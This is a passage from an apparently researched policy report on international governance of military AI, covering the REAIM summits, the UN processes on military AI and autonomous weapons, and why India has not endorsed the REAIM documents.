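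**The rise of a UN track** is a third explanation, which Harjani and Liu call misleading. They point out that the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. This shows that the two sponsors did not see the forums as competing, but other governments may have. Afina reports that a significant number of states, across regions, doubted whether a forum outside the UN could last. Many wanted formal talks in the UN, where the rules of procedure are clear, especially states that lacked the resources to take part fully in both forums. Some also asked how REAIM's hosts decided whom to invite.

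Her consultations took place before the A Coruña summit and covered the first two documents. They show that preferring the UN was a real reason for states to stay out, but they do not show that it caused the later fall.

The document's greater detail may also have deterred some states. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. This fits Persi Paoli's warning in Seoul and the consultations, where states without a national policy on military AI said that lacking one had made endorsement harder. A government with no policy can easily support a general principle, but has more to work out before it supports audit trails and legal reviews.

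The best-supported explanations are transatlantic uncertainty and unease about concrete commitments, since both come from people involved in the summit. Neither Reuters nor RSIS measures how many states each factor affected. Declining to endorse also doesn't mean that a state has rejected REAIM, as Afina found that many states that declined to endorse the Blueprint kept attending the regional consultations.

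### The UN track

The UN now discusses military AI in two separate processes. The broader one began with the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, which led to a June 2025 report by the Secretary-General compiling the views of states and others. A second resolution, 80/58, set up informal exchanges on that report, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Participants discussed subjects from basic terminology to the next steps for talks among states. According to RSIS's July commentary, neither the report nor the exchanges had yet produced specific areas of consensus.

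The other process covers only LAWS. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

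The Geneva decision goes further than REAIM by giving experts a drafting task and a deadline, but it covers a much narrower subject.

### The Nairobi summit

Kenya plans to host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced the plan in Geneva on 19 June 2026, two days after the UN exchanges ended. Kenya will be the first African host, according to Etyang's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (2026). Thigo said the summit would focus on putting responsible AI into practice through capacity building, institutional readiness and international cooperation. Kenya's Ministry of Defence has since reported on its preparations in *Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit* (2026).

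Kenya has experience because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and hosted regional consultations in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether the Nairobi summit would produce a fourth document. In his commentary for RSIS, Harjani advises against making a new document the main aim. He suggests working groups that would write guidelines on specific problems, a permanent forum with private companies, and regional consultations that do more to build states' expertise. The forum would revive part of the Commission's proposal for a permanent dialogue, but with a narrower focus on industry.

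## Why has India not endorsed the REAIM documents, and what has Rajagopalan said about it?

India has not endorsed any of the three REAIM documents, and no official explanation has been found. Its UN statements suggest that it accepts most of the principles but objects to small groups of states making rules outside the UN. Analysts say India also wants to remain free to act against China and Pakistan. No comment by Rajagopalan on India and REAIM has been found.

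### India's record at the three summits

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers of the Call to Action, including China but not India. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) correctly reports that India did not endorse it but wrongly says the same of China.

No official list of the Blueprint's endorsers was found, so this account of 2024 relies on secondary sources. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that India attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Blueprint. Prasad's *AI in Warfare* (2024) also reports that India declined. Pakistan endorsed it, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), which cites South Korea's foreign ministry.

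For 2026, the list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes Pakistan but not India.

| Document | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Did not endorse | Not on the Dutch list | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

India did not join the American-led Political Declaration either, as Bhatt and Bharadwaj, researchers at the think tank Carnegie India, note in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

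### What India tells the UN

India set out its general position in 2025, when the UN Secretary-General collected states' views on military AI. In its 11-point *UNSG Submission*, India supports collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" the development, deployment and use of military AI, accepts that international humanitarian law applies in full, and calls human judgement and oversight essential.

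India's conditions are that rules focus on how armed forces apply and use AI, "not on the technology and its constituent components", that they not stigmatise the technology or restrict access to it for economic development, and that they respect national jurisdiction and each country's capacities. The first condition is hard to reconcile with India's support for regulating AI development, because a rule about how engineers build a system may have to cover its data and software.

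Most of the Call to Action is compatible with this position. Like India, its supporters want humans to remain responsible, military AI to comply with international law, and developing countries to share in the benefits. But REAIM also asks for data protection and quality controls, including for training data, from the early design phase, which India could see as regulation of AI's components. The Call also gives companies, universities and civil society a large role, while India's submission does not mention them. India's UN statements cite neither point as a reason for not endorsing the REAIM documents.

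India came closest to giving an official reason on 15 June 2026, at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the Indian ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, warned that the growing number of separate processes carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rules. He said that plurilateral initiatives, in which a limited group of states acts together, should "reinforce and enrich" established multilateral processes, not replace them. NDTV does not report that he mentioned REAIM, but REAIM fits the description.

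Singh also said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", and asked states to preserve human judgement throughout the AI lifecycle. Endorsers of the Blueprint had affirmed almost the same thing about responsibility. India and the REAIM states therefore publicly agree on the principle that matters most to the Commission.

The fragmentation argument doesn't fully explain India's absence. The Blueprint's endorsers also wanted REAIM to complement UN talks, so India could have signed and held them to that aim. India doesn't avoid smaller groups in general, either. Saalman describes its leading role in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments and experts that promotes responsible AI. India's objection seems specific to military rules, where a text drafted elsewhere could affect its own forces.

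### The domestic framework

India cites its own framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence as evidence that it takes the subject seriously. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government's military research agency, produced the framework, known as ETAI. It has five principles:

- reliability and robustness;
- safety and security;
- transparency;
- fairness;
- privacy.

MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a commentary from a defence think tank in New Delhi, says the framework includes a method for assessing AI projects by risk. India presented the framework at a side event in Geneva on the day of Singh's speech. On 21 October 2026, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that India "has developed" it, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence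 through framework for evaluation* (2026). In its 2025 submission, India had described the work as still under way.

The framework overlaps with the Commission's advice on testing and national policy. However, none of the framework's five principles concerns human responsibility, which India affirms separately in its UN statements. Engineers could use the principles to judge a targeting program, but they would need other rules to decide who must approve an attack and who answers for a mistake.

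The lack of a national policy, which made endorsement harder for some states, may also have kept India from endorsing the documents in 2023 and 2024. India had created a Defence AI Council in 2019 and published a list of 75 priority areas, but Prasad, writing for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies in New Delhi, called the country a beginner in defence AI and urged it to write a comprehensive strategy. This explanation is less convincing for 2026, when India was already promoting its framework abroad as a possible basis for international discussion.

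### Autonomous weapons

India's position on lethal autonomous weapon systems is older and more detailed. India wants states to negotiate about these weapons in the UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts especially harmful arms. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018 and contributed to the 11 guiding principles the group adopted in 2019.

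In December 2023, India voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons that 152 states supported. It argued that the expert group was the right forum, and that simultaneous processes could duplicate work or create parallel sets of rules. Bhatt and Bharadwaj suggest further reasons, which they present as probable and not as India's own account. The group has military, technical and legal expertise that the General Assembly lacks, and has already done years of work. The major militaries developing autonomous weapons also prefer it, and rules made without their support might have little effect.

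India considers treaty negotiations premature, though it does not reject binding law in principle. States still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. China, for example, has described such weapons as fully autonomous and impossible to stop after launch, a definition that would exclude most systems armies are likely to buy. MP-IDSA adds that the technology is still developing and that legal limits could also hold back civilian uses. India therefore supports a voluntary political declaration based on the 11 principles. Governments agreed in November 2026 to develop rules, but these may not be binding, so India could still get the kind of document it prefers.

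This position makes India's absence from REAIM harder to explain, because the three REAIM documents are voluntary political texts and the argument against premature treaties does not apply to them. The choice of forum is a better explanation. India's record on autonomous weapons fits a preference for forums where it can block agreement and the major military powers take part, rather than for the UN in general. India opposed the 2023 resolution in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat but a majority vote is enough to adopt a resolution. In the expert group, a single state can block agreement.

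### Nuclear weapons

India's record on nuclear weapons shows a similar gap between the principles it accepts and the documents it endorses. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution urges states to keep human oversight central to nuclear decisions and to publish policies that reflect this. It also warns about automation bias, technical faults, cyberattacks and shorter decision times.

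Ballawar (2026) writes in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that India abstained. Yet on 24 February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans".

Ballawar, a policy specialist formerly associated with India's foreign ministry, interprets the abstention as an objection to how the resolution frames the problem. In this interpretation, India thinks the text neglects the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and fears that it could lead to unequal obligations. This is plausible, since India has long asked for disarmament rules that apply equally to everyone. But Ballawar does not quote an official explanation of the vote, and abstaining also spares India from any expectation that it will publish a policy on AI in its nuclear forces.

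Misri's statement brings India closer to the Commission's nuclear recommendation, which states could pursue through national declarations. In 2025, the Commission did not include India among the countries with such commitments. But both the statement and the recommendation are narrower than the Blueprint's wording.

India has published little about the systems that would inform a nuclear decision. According to Saalman, Indian AI task forces and envoys are reluctant to discuss nuclear applications, and a wide-ranging 2022 report on military AI from the Department of Defence Production does not contain the word "nuclear". The basic official account of who can order a launch dates from 2003 and gives sole authority to a political council chaired by the prime minister.

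Discomfort with the Blueprint's nuclear passage could help explain India's decision in 2024, but not its other two decisions, because the other documents have no such passage.

### The case for staying out

MP-IDSA makes the strongest security case for keeping India's options open, although it is discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, not REAIM. India has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, and China is working to bring AI and autonomy into its forces. A treaty that imposed the same limits on everyone could lock in the lead of whichever country was ahead when it took effect, and if that country were China, India would have accepted a lasting disadvantage.

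The institute supports this with India's record on earlier agreements. India refused to join the NPT and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which MP-IDSA calls discriminatory because they would have limited India's deterrent while other countries kept theirs. Under the NPT, only countries that tested a device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and India first tested one in 1974. India also stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of its border with Pakistan. But it joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and MP-IDSA suggests it did so because they impose universal, verified bans. This explanation fits the chemical convention better, because the biological one has no verification system.

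India also has practical uses for autonomous systems. Bhatt and Bharadwaj mention surveillance along remote and mountainous borders, operations where an enemy has cut communications, and anti-piracy patrols. For example, India sent an uncrewed SeaGuardian aircraft to assess a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea.

These are good reasons to be wary of a treaty, but much weaker reasons to refuse a REAIM document, because none of the three is legally binding. Pakistan has endorsed two of them, even though it borders India and has nuclear weapons too. India's decisions do not follow its rivals' choices either. It stayed out in 2023, when China endorsed, and again in 2024 and 2026, when China declined and Pakistan endorsed.

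A better argument for caution is that voluntary texts can become law. Bhatt and Bharadwaj point out that the General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space in 1963, four years before the Outer Space Treaty. They cite this in support of a political declaration on autonomous weapons as a first step, but it also gives a government that fears future limits a reason not to endorse language that others may later try to make binding.

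### The case against waiting

Prasad makes the opposing case most directly. She describes India's approach in 2024 as "wait and watch" and argues that India should take part while the rules are still at an early stage, so that it can shape them to suit its interests instead of trying to change them later, as it had to with nuclear agreements. For this comparison she cites a September 2024 *Indian Express* article by C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign-policy analyst.

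MP-IDSA concludes from this nuclear history that India was right to refuse unequal rules, while Prasad concludes from the same history that letting others write the rules harms India. Her conclusion is weaker than it looks, because India took part in negotiating both the NPT and the CTBT and still could not accept the results. Taking part in negotiations gives a country a chance to influence the text, but other states can outvote it or go ahead without it.

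Even so, MP-IDSA shares some of Prasad's concern. It warns that if the expert group on autonomous weapons fails, the General Assembly could vote for a restrictive treaty. India might then be excluded "either from the norm-making process, or from technological innovation". To avoid this, the institute wants India to push for a political declaration while it still can, and to promote confidence-building measures and testing standards.

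India can also influence a text without endorsing it, by taking part in summits and consultations. But because it has refused the whole document, it has less standing to argue over the details when endorsing states discuss how to keep audit trails or conduct legal reviews. This loss would matter more if those practices became the model for a UN text or a condition of military cooperation, and so far there is little sign of either.

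### What the UN exchanges reveal

India co-sponsored the June 2026 exchanges, which the UN's disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea, the two countries that started REAIM. India's willingness to discuss military AI with them in a UN setting is the best evidence that it objects to REAIM as a forum. India also spoke at the meeting and promoted its own framework there, so "wait and watch" is an outdated description of its position.

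The co-sponsorship does not rule out that India wants to avoid limits on its weapons. The exchanges were informal and imposed no such limits, so even a government determined to avoid them could sponsor the exchanges. They are also weak evidence of influence, since they led to no early consensus. A harder test would come if UN members proposed detailed commitments like those in Pathways to Action, such as legal reviews and incident reports. India's acceptance would suggest that its main objection to REAIM was the choice of forum, while a refusal would make a wish to avoid limits the more convincing explanation.
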